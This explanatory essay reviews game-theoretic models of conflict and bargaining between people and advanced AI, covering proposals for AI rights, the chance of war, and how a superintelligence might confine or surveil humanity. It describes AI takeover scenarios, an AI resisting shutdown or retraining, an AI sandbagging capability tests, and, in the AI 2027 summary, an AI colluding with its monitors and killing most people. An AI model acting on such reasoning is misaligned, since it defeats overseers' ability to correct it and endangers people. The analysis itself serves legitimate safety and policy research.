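- People's cost of conflict is the fraction of their earlier welfare that they would lose if they and the AI reached no agreement. This needn't involve a war. An AI could make people poorer just by outbidding them for land and energy.
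- The AI's cost of conflict, which I is sometimes useful to write as *c*, is the output it would lose through people's resistance, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

The model divides one unit of resources between people and the AI. Before AI, people had the whole unit. If AI triples the productivity of the resources people hold, they need only a third of the unit to be as well off as before.

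Now suppose the AI has no concern for people. Without their help, and with all the resources to itself, it would produce a fraction θ of its maximum. If it gives people a share *x* and they cooperate, it produces 1 − *x* of that maximum, so it gains from the bargain only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Since people need more than a third to end up better off, trade can benefit both sides only if θ is below two thirds.

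For example, an AI that is 50% independent could give people 40% of the resources and produce 60% of its maximum, more than the 50% it would produce alone. An AI that is 80% independent would give them at most 20%, which isn't enough. The calculation also assumes that people can keep working with less than a third of the resources. If they needed 40% to keep working, the limit on the AI's independence would fall from two thirds to 60%.

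If people can do damage, the most the AI would give them rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + *c*. A fully independent AI gains nothing from human help, so the most it would give them is *c*. People would then have to be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. The next table repeats the calculation for other gains in productivity, again assuming that people can keep working on less than the share they need.

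| Gain in the productivity of people's resources | Share people need to be as well off as before | Trade can leave them better off only if the AI's independence is below | Loss they must be able to impose on a fully independent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | more than 50% |
| 3 times | 33% | 67% | more than 33% |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% | more than 10% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% | more than 1% |

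If AI made people's resources vastly more productive, even a small remaining need for human help could be enough to make trade work. But trade wouldn't work with an AI that didn't need people at all and that they couldn't hurt, however large the gain in productivity, because any resources it left them would be a loss to it.

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition for trade, because a more capable AI gains more from people's help but also produces more without them, and the two effects cancel out. Capability still matters because it probably makes the AI more independent and makes any given attack less important to it. If people can destroy 40 power stations, they threaten 40% of the output of an AI that runs on 100, but only 4% if it runs on 1,000. Mohseni assumes both trends rather than deriving them from the model. The AI might continue to depend on people if new kinds of work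 for them keep appearing.

### Who would get the benefit?

Even when a bargain could leave people better off, they may end up worse off if the AI has the stronger bargaining position. Suppose the AI depends on people completely, but they can keep working with only 10% of the resources and would lose 70% of their pre-AI welfare if they refused a deal. An AI that could dictate terms would offer them just the 10%. With a threefold gain in productivity, Mohseni's formula puts their welfare at about 41% of its pre-AI level. They would accept, because refusing would leave them with 30%.

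Competition between AIs for human help would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, so it wouldn't help people once no AI needed them. This also limits the protection that people get from rivalry in Thompson's model. Competition between people would lower their share. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, each can undercut the others, and Mohseni shows that each then gets no more than it would have without an agreement.

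The main beneficiaries would therefore be people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere. The few companies that make advanced chips might do well until the AI was nearly independent, long after most other people had stopped being useful to it and lost their bargaining power.

Once the AI no longer needs people, only their ability to harm it keeps their share of resources up, and Mohseni recommends preserving that ability. But that ability also makes them a threat. An AI that shares resources only because people could destroy a third of its output would do better if they couldn't, so it has a reason to disarm them. Mohseni also finds that a growing AI can't easily commit to keeping today's terms, which gives people a reason to halt its growth while they still can.

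### An AI that doesn't need people

Barnett (2024), in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that an AI's growing independence could make people safer as well as more vulnerable. As people become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less to gain from it. Barnett compares people's position with that of hunter-gatherers today, who hardly ever stand in anyone's way because they don't run the world's major governments. If they did, others might have strong reasons to oppose them.

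One objection is that people kill huge numbers of wild animals by clearing forests and building roads, even though they don't regard the animals as a threat. Barnett replies that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, plan ahead and keep agreements, so a society of AIs could accommodate them more easily. People might also use technology to enhance their abilities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated this with Barnett, doubted that negotiation would help for long. He argued that if AIs didn't care about people, the AIs could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and take their property, and that people would have less and less to offer in exchange for being spared.

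Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If the AI's goals are modest enough that it can achieve them without taking anything from people, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and can go on living as before. But if its goals are open-ended, it will also want their land, energy and materials. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the AI wants.

The hunter-gatherer comparison also leaves out the possibility that people could build a rival AI. Hunter-gatherers are harmless to modern states partly because they cannot build a modern army. People who still had chip factories and data centres might be able to build an AI that could threaten the superintelligence, even if they contributed nothing to its economy.

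## Would mutual fear lead to a fight, and could law or deals prevent it?

As long as people and an AI can seriously harm each other, each has a reason to worry that the other will act first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on machines that carry out an assigned objective in an unforeseen way, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss Totschnig's later claim that even well-disposed sides could end up at war if, for a short time, each had the power to eliminate the other.

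Whether fear leads to war depends largely on what a side could gain by attacking an opponent that meant to keep the peace.

### When attacking is best whatever the other side does

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would push people and AIs into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Their argument concerns misaligned AIs that are roughly as capable as people, though possibly considerably more or less capable. Such AIs are too strong for people to control reliably but too weak to fight people without risk.

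Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shared only 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI would have reason to resist, and the police and eventually the army would side with the company. The company would get the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone else would share the risk of retaliation.

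Salib and Goldstein call these moves "attacks". People attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an AI attacks people by doing anything that stops them from pursuing their goals. Both sides aim for a permanent victory, because a partly defeated opponent could strike back. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who had tried to switch it off would still face everyone else. Either side can instead ignore the other. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first.

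| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to people. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. The two sides then get 2,000 in total, compared with 6,000 if they had ignored each other.

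This result depends only on the order of these numbers, which comes from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what there was to win, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war where both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Like Saklakov's term "confront", "attack" covers everything from retraining a model to a massacre, so the game predicts a struggle for control but not necessarily deaths.

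### When peace depends on what each side expects

Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings only 2,500, perhaps because the loser would destroy much of the prize. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,500 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 2,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An AI that expects to be left alone now does better by leaving people alone, but one that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Peace and war are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, a side does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than one in three. People who wrongly put that chance at 40% would attack an AI that wanted peace.

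The two games differ in whether a side gains more from a surprise attack than from peace. A prisoner's dilemma is more likely if an attacker could win quickly, with few losses, and seize a lot of resources. An assurance game is more likely if war would be very destructive, victory is uncertain, or the two sides have a lot to gain from each other later. In a third game, chicken, a war between two attackers is worse for each side than giving in. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge these alternatives, but choose the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. Their conclusion that conflict is the default therefore depends on payoffs that they consider reasonable but haven't measured.

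Saklakov extends the earlier comparison between taking over and complying by adding people's choice to trust the AI or shut it down before it acts. If the AI would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. If it would lose nothing, there is no stable peace, because people who foresee a takeover shut the AI down first, and an AI that foresees the shutdown has no reason to hold back. An AI that would neither gain nor lose might still cooperate, but people would be relying on how it chose between two equally good options.

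Proof of the AI's good intentions would keep the peace in Saklakov's game but not in Salib and Goldstein's. In Saklakov's, people attack only out of fear, and would rather trust an AI that was going to cooperate because it is useful to them. In Salib and Goldstein's, they would attack even an AI they knew to be peaceful, because they want its computers for a better AI.

Fear can also change the AI's incentives. Saklakov notes that an AI would have more reason to fight if it expected people to attack soon. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99 and a takeover carries a penalty equal to 20 steps of reward. If the risk of shutdown is 0.1% per step, the AI does better by complying, by about 12 steps of reward. If nervous overseers raise the risk to 1% as a precaution, it does better by taking over, by about 29 steps, so the precaution would give the AI a reason to do what they feared.

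People could shut down even an AI with no wish to fight if they couldn't tell that it was safe. Saklakov warns that calculating an AI's incentives exactly may be impractical, because the computation can grow far too quickly as the problem gets more complex. But this is a worst-case result, and rougher tests might still be good enough to build some trust.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

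Threatening to punish an AI doesn't help in Salib and Goldstein's default game, because the AI already expects people to switch it off and has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether people could give it something to lose by granting it rights.

An obvious candidate is a right for an AI not to be deleted, permanently switched off or given new goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work almost constantly for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The right would make exploitation less bad for the AI and less profitable for people.

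| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI obeys because it gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking. People exploit it because they get 3,500 that way, compared with 3,000 if they ignore it. Both sides do better than they would in a war, so at first this looks like a success.

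Oddly, this peace lasts only while people treat the AI badly. If they became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

Peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the default game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right can satisfy both sides.

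Finally, the AI has little reason to believe that the right will last. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they would always be tempted to take it back, especially if they thought the AI was growing more powerful and this was their last chance to stop it.

### How contracts are meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Companies already have such rights, although they aren't human and pursue goals of their own.

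The proposal starts from an ordinary sale. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a dishonest seller can do the same to the buyer. Without courts, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so sensible people don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, and each side does better by keeping the bargain.

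If people and AIs signed a contract promising not to overthrow each other, no independent court would survive a successful takeover to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. At present, though, the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time or threaten to delete the AI for making the deal.

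This is why the AI would also need property rights and the right to sue. Salib and Goldstein compare it to Jewish merchants in Portugal, whose wealth the Inquisition could seize. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover their loans once the borrower was in prison.

An attack is worth 5,000 and a single trade only 3, but an attack happens only once and ends all trade, while two sides at peace can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. If both expect trade to continue at least that long, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

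### How much trade would be enough?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so war is still possible if each side expects it. The next table uses their payoffs to show how sure a side must be that the other intends peace before trading is better for it than attacking.

| Number of trades, if peace lasts | Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed that the other won't attack |
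|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Almost any suspicion is enough to start a war if trade is worth only slightly more than conquest. But if trade is worth several times more, even a distrustful side does better by risking it. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, and if they are right, their solution would be fairly robust.

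Two of their simplifications make this look easier than it is. First, they leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. With a discount factor of γ per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3 / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the total is only 300. To reach 5,000, γ would have to be at least 0.9994. An AI that made thousands of trades a day might well discount that little from one trade to the next, but the trades would still have to be valuable enough. If it discounted rewards by 5% a year, it would need to gain about 5% of the value of conquest from trade every year.

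The second is that an attacker in the model loses everything it has earned from trade. In one example, three trades are worth 4 each and conquest is worth 10, so trading is worth more, 12 to 10. But suppose an AI has completed two trades and can keep the 8 it earned. It then chooses between another 4 from the third trade and another 10 from an attack. An AI that keeps its earnings has a reason to stay peaceful only if the remaining trade is worth more than conquest, and an AI that is steadily replacing human workers might expect useful trade to end soon.

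Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep AIs trading with people long after AIs surpass them at every task. An AI short of computer chips, for example, might pay people to maintain its servers, because people can do the work without using chips. Like the economics writer Noah Smith, they make an exception for an AI short of energy, but they suggest a more powerful AI might avoid competing with people for energy by building fusion reactors. It might also build maintenance machines that need fewer chips, and then people would lose the work.

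They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded with each other have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the groups studied were all human and could go on being useful to each other. Trade also doesn't always prevent war. Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the wars arguably caused by fear of a rising power, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners when it began.

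### An AI too strong for the law to matter

The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it wouldn't work on the most capable ones. Such an AI "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no danger in attacking them. If the first AIs that people considered for rights were this powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, humans would die whether or not they granted the rights.

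They argue that an AI could ignore the drawbacks of war only if it were nearly certain of winning, with weapons that were cheap to make and left everything it wanted intact. It would also have to win before people could destroy their own factories and data centres. A superintelligence might not meet these conditions, so it could still have a reason to trade.

This is only somewhat reassuring, because an AI that fell short today could keep trading until it no longer fell short. The argument also doesn't fully support the statement about death, since an AI with nothing to fear from people would have one less reason to kill them.

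### Why two rational sides might still fight

War destroys resources, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than that, such as an equal split, is better for both than war.

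The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states still fail to reach such deals. Two of his answers were that they misjudge each other's strength and that they can't trust each other to keep the terms. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AIs with broadly human capabilities and argues that both problems would be especially likely between such AIs and people.

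Misjudgement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret what happens inside the systems, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. If each side in the example above thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the resources by fighting, and no division can give both that much.

Mohseni shows how the AI could make this problem worse. If people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly on their tests. In Mohseni's model, it does this whether or not it is aligned, provided that highly capable AIs are fairly rare, and that the AI loses little by hiding its capability and is hard enough to catch. People then can't learn from the tests which AIs are highly capable, and they can't treat concealment as evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises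 against halting an AI based on its capability alone.

The commitment problem arises because a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability could make this problem severe. Suppose people now get 40 units of wealth a year and an AI gets 60. If the AI keeps growing, there will be 300 units to share, but it will be strong enough to leave people only 20. People who foresee this will halt its growth and keep their 40. Both sides would have preferred a future in which people got 50 and the AI got 250. The AI could promise people 50 today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

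Mohseni proves this more generally in a two-period model. People halt the AI's development whenever the later agreement would give them less than the present one. If the AI could commit in advance to a later division, people would never halt development that could benefit both sides. The problem also wouldn't arise if the AI cared enough about people, because they wouldn't need to fear its later terms.

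Halting development may seem peaceful to people, but it is an attack in Salib and Goldstein's sense, and the AI might fight to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this conflict because it makes both sides richer. But in the numerical example, total wealth triples and people still do better by halting. To prefer trade, people would also need to expect enough of the new wealth to reach them.

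Avoiding war also doesn't guarantee people good terms. Suppose a superintelligence has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of resources. It can expect to get about 98% of the total by fighting, and people can expect about 1%. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave people between 1% and 2%, but people might have to give up nearly everything to get that deal.

### Could giving AIs property make things worse?

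An AI with property could use it to buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could turn a moderately powerful AI into one that no longer needed or feared people. If it then attacked, people would have missed their chance to fight it while they could still win.

They reply that rights can't make a war more likely, because war is practically certain without them. At worst, rights would delay it. But this reply assumes that the situation without rights is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is an assurance game, people and the AI might have kept the peace without rights, and the AI's extra wealth would then add to the danger.

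Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by combining rights with duties. An AI would lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, or if it bought weapons or political influence. It might have to report how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Courts would set penalties according to how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it hadn't yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a general right to privacy, since secrecy would make it harder to judge their strength.

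An AI could obey most of these rules and still become independent. It could buy generators and pay for robots to repair its servers as part of ordinary business, and each purchase would reduce its need for people. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from improving at tasks that people still do better. This could slow the process, but people would have to give up some of the benefits of better AI to remain useful to it.

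One proposal is for people to preserve their ability to do damage, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. The AI would lose more than people, who could do most of their ordinary computing without such chips. But the AI would then have a reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

Goldstein proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions to make war less likely. Writing with Salib, he leaves open whether AIs should have political rights, noting that foreign companies can usually rely on their contracts without having a vote. A vote might help AIs protect their property from a future government, but it would also give them another way to gain power over people.

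### Who would be making the deal?

The models so far mostly treat humanity as one player. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on Salib and Goldstein's work, points out that the first very advanced AI would deal with particular laboratories, companies and governments, each with its own interests. An AI could keep its bargain with one company and still fear a government that had promised it nothing. It could also find human allies. Saklakov expects competition between human groups to make peace harder, because one group might offer an AI rewards for helping it against another. He also suspects that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the other AIs into a conflict.

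Totschnig's model, as Mossakowski and Grass describe it, is an assurance game in which people can move first. Under this model, people should surrender to the AI to show that they are no threat if they think the probability that it is cooperative is above a moderate threshold. Mossakowski and Grass object that attack and surrender aren't the only options, and that a game with one turn is too simple. People could instead show their willingness to cooperate over time, for example by gradually giving a developing AI more freedom. This is a fair objection to models with a single irreversible choice, including Salib and Goldstein's default game, but it doesn't apply to their repeated trades. But taking more time helps only if people can still correct a mistake, and they might not have long if the AI is improving rapidly.

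Mossakowski and Grass hope for a relationship in which each side tries to do what is best for the other. They say this requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is also trying to help, and be able to detect betrayal. They also say current AI development meets none of these three conditions.

### Would anyone believe the promises?

Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AIs rights before they become dangerous, as soon as they can benefit from using those rights. People would be giving up profits they could have kept by force, which would make their promise more believable than words alone. Some current systems may not be ready, since a customer reportedly talked one company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Rights granted early could also be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would agree to withdraw them after a serious attack,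 but if AIs expected this too, they would have less reason to trust the rights.

An AI might also doubt that an offer was real. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations, such as the fictional company in the blackmail experiment. A model that has learned about such tests could reasonably suspect that a generous offer was another test. To make their offers believable, developers might have to stop using false offers in tests, or give AIs a way to check which offers are real.

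People would have similar doubts about the AI's promises. Mossakowski and Grass describe a small practical case involving Cade, a system of several AI agents built on Claude. At first, Cade's operator had to approve everything it did in the outside world. Over about three months, Cade and the operator gradually negotiated more freedom for it, until it could write emails and contact people on its own. So a person and an AI can agree on terms and revise them, at least when the person can still switch the AI off.

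Cade also keeps a log of times when its training to be compliant conflicted with a position it had recorded earlier. In six cases it complied without noticing the conflict during the conversation, and in one it noticed and kept to its position. These are only seven cases, counted by Cade itself, but they suggest that an AI could make a sincere promise and still break it because it couldn't reliably control its own behaviour. Each new session of Cade also begins by reading files from earlier sessions and deciding whether to accept their contents, so a later session might reject an agreement that an earlier one had made.

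Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AIs to future agreements while people can still halt AI development, because the AIs will have more bargaining power later. Even an early agreement has to hold against a system that may become clever enough to get around it. Once people can no longer enforce the agreement themselves, they would need another AI to enforce it, or a constraint built into the AI that made it. They would then have to trust that other AI or the constraint, which Mohseni considers another form of the alignment problem.

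## What would it take to confine and monitor people?

An AI that didn't trust people's promises could limit what they were able to do. People might hardly notice the limits, or they might lose almost everything they value, depending on which abilities the AI considered a threat and how closely it could monitor people.

### What could an AI take away?

An AI could ban a few technologies and leave the rest of human life alone. Researchers at MIRI have proposed that people impose rules of this kind on themselves. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave present, safe applications in use. It would cap the computing used to train a model, restrict some research, and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s,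 a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty is needed because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. A superintelligence that wanted no rivals could enforce much the same rules on people while exempting itself.

A lower ceiling on technology would be easier to enforce. If the AI banned electricity, any lit street would reveal a violation, whereas enforcing a ban on large clusters of chips requires finding out who has them and what they are running. But many people would die without modern supply chains. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares mentions a future in which humanity is "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level", though he thinks it unlikely. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced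 AI, replied that people might just get a small share of resources, and that the AI could avoid imposing either limit while giving up little.

An AI that controlled the chip factories and data centres could still let people use advanced computers, as long as it decided which programs the machines could run. People might have excellent medicine and entertainment without being able to use the same hardware to train a rival AI.

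Other proposals limit where people live. Shulman imagines a "human habitat/retirement home" whose guards also help to run it and control its technology. If the habitat were sealed, the AI could inspect everything that went in or out. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a limit on resources instead of location, in which people get a fixed allotment of matter and computing power. They could live very well on it but never become the equals of the AIs that held everything else. This outcome requires AIs that care about people at least slightly.

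A zoo keeps animals because it wants the animals themselves, while a farm keeps them for what they produce. Soares grants that an AI might sell people to aliens who would keep them in a zoo. If Anyone Builds It, the website for his book with Yudkowsky, extends the comparison with farming to reproduction, since farmers don't let bulls and cows mate as they choose. An AI that kept people for something they produced would have the same reason to control who had children.

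Finally, an AI could store people as data. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states to sell to aliens. The discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes a version that stores less, in which the AI keeps only genetic data and internet archives. Everyone now alive would be dead, but the AI could later rebuild humanity from these records, with AIs pretending to be people in the first new society. Even with complete brain scans, people disagree about whether a restored copy would be the same person. Storage would be very secure for the AI because a scan can't build anything unless someone runs it.

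### The creatures at the end of *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI's robots start out in special economic zones, and people keep the rest of the world. The robots then fill these zones, new zones and large parts of the ocean, until the only land left for them to expand into is where people live. People end up on something like a reservation without being fenced in, because the AI has taken the land around them.

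In mid-2030 the AI, called Consensus-1, finds people too much of an obstacle. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival.

The story also includes human-like creatures that Consensus-1 has bioengineered, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like an office all day, read reports of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives that Consensus-1 inherited from an earlier model. The AI keeps these creatures but no actual people. It kills people because they are in the way, not in self-defence, since everyone in the story knows by then that people would lose a fight.

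Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only the AI has such advanced technology in the scenario. If people had it too, he argues, the biological attack would be far from certain to work. Better defences would also make people harder to confine, so an AI that planned to confine them would have a reason to keep it from them early on.

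### What would the AI have to detect?

If a rival superintelligence required a large data centre, the AI could look for buildings, power lines, waste heat and deliveries of chips. It would have to watch perhaps a few thousand sites and the factories that supplied them, but could ignore what most people did at home.

The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the limit of 16 H100s, with the chips running at half their maximum speed, the same work would take nearly 2,000 years. If researchers found better methods that got the same result with a thousandth of the computing, it would take two years, or a week with a hundred-thousandth. Those runs didn't produce a superintelligence, so a rival might need much more computing, or much less if it worked on different principles.

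Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who debated Barnett, takes the second possibility seriously. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a "brain in a box in a basement", which improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. The human brain shows that learning on so little energy doesn't break any physical law. It runs on about 20 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over its first 20 years, roughly what an average American home uses in four months. Nobody knows how to build a machine that learns so efficiently, and the brain had the benefit of a very long evolution. But if somebody found out how, a rival's electricity use might not stand out from the neighbours'.

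Watching data centres would then be nearly useless. The AI would have to check billions of ordinary computers, or watch the people who knew enough to use them for this purpose. It might also have to suppress the knowledge, which would mean monitoring what people taught, wrote and said to each other. Alternatively, it could confiscate every computer more powerful than a pocket calculator and watch people less closely. Each improvement in the efficiency of AI would force it to impose stricter limits on technology or closer surveillance.

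The monitoring would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to build a rival over a century, and the AI has a 99.9% chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses at least one is about 63%. To reduce this to 0.1%, the AI would have to miss no more than one attempt in a million.

The AI would have several chances to stop each attempt to build a rival, because people would have to find collaborators, get hardware, train the system, test it and give it enough machines to matter. If six independent checks each missed one attempt in ten, together they would miss one in a million. The checks might not be independent, though, since a group that had learned to deceive one of the AI's guards could probably deceive others of the same kind. Even so, a rival that escaped detection would start out small, and the AI might destroy it before it became dangerous.

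### Guards who are cheaper than food

Governments already use AI for surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that it greatly reduces the money and labour needed to watch large numbers of people. Governments use the results for predictive policing, which lets them act against people before they have done anything. Today, the police miss many offences because they have limited staff and attention. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, so that even the most minor offences were discovered and punished, and people could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience. An AI that cared only about its own safety would need to enforce only the few rules that protected it, and could ignore offences such as theft and speeding.

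Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them. He expects that people would try to subvert the monitoring, and asks why a superintelligence would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

Shulman replies that several superintelligent police for every person would use much less energy than that person's food contains, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. He also says that the AI wouldn't have to invent anything to guard people, because a society of AIs would already need machines that nobody could break into or turn against it. Guarding people would only take some more of these machines.

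We can check the first part. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts. A server with eight H100s, which can run a large AI model, draws up to about 10,000 watts, as much as 100 people, but it can handle many tasks at once. The table shows the power needed to guard eight billion people under different assumptions. For comparison, the world now generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts (trillion watts) of electricity.

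| What each person's guards use | Power per person | Power for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One guard as efficient as a human brain | 20 watts | 0.16 terawatts |
| Five guards as efficient as a human brain | 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts |
| A hundredth of a present-day server | 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts |
| A whole present-day server | 10,000 watts | 80 terawatts |

If the guards used one server per person, they would need about 23 times the world's electricity. Shulman's claim is therefore false for an AI that has only today's hardware and power stations and wants to watch everyone that closely. If one server could follow 100 people, the guards would use as much energy as the people's bodies, or nearly a quarter of the world's electricity. An AI that had just taken over could manage that, but it would be a heavy demand on its power supply.

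For a more advanced AI, Shulman is right by a wide margin. Five AI guards as efficient as a human brain would use 20 watts each, or 100 watts in total, which is no more than the person they guarded. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, which is generous, feeding that person takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of the same sunlight would supply 2,000 watts, enough for 100 guards. An AI that could collect the Sun's whole output could run a present-day server for every person on about a fifth of a trillionth of it.

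These figures leave out cameras, robots and the work of installing them. They are also based on a guard needing no more power than a human brain, although Shulman has superintelligent guards in mind. But even many times this much energy would be less than a trillionth of what the Sun provides.

No human government could come close to this level of surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for around 16 million people, or one for every 180. Counting informants, it had roughly one for every 60. Three AI guards per person would be more than 500 times the Stasi's full-time staffing. Even the Stasi couldn't watch everyone continuously, because watching one person around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week. Guarding all of humanity that way would take more than 30 billion people.

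### Could people outwit the guards?

Cheap guards would be of little use if people could fool them, which is Soares's main concern. *AI 2027* gives an example of failed monitoring, in which a company uses older AI models to watch a newer one, called Agent-5. Two of the older models are obsolete, and another is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system, and it makes sure the humans in charge never see evidence that would worry them.

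In that story, weaker minds are trying to watch a stronger one, whereas a superintelligence watching people would have the advantage. People would have to plan a complicated technical project in secret, under guards who understood it better and could think much faster than they did. They could succeed only if they found a weakness the AI had overlooked or if the guards changed sides.

Shulman's calculation shows that an advanced AI would have the resources to guard people, but Soares could still be correct that killing them would be easier. The calculation is also little help to people during a takeover, when the AI has few machines to spare and the guards are still unproven. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that protecting both people and the AIs' world from human mistakes takes few resources once the AIs have a strong enough advantage, and that the danger of extinction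 lies mainly in the period before that.

### Why regimes fall, and why an AI's might not

Even a dictator with excellent surveillance depends on other people to act on the information. The East German government fell despite the Stasi's files. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this weakness and several others. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something different. Their soldiers and officials may disobey. Institutions also drift away from their founders' aims as new people reinterpret them. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant government that wants to preserve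 a constitution forever:

1. It builds an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It gives that AI control of the police and the army, or designs all police and military robots to obey the constitution. They also watch for attempts to build robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check whether the versions in use still have the same goal.

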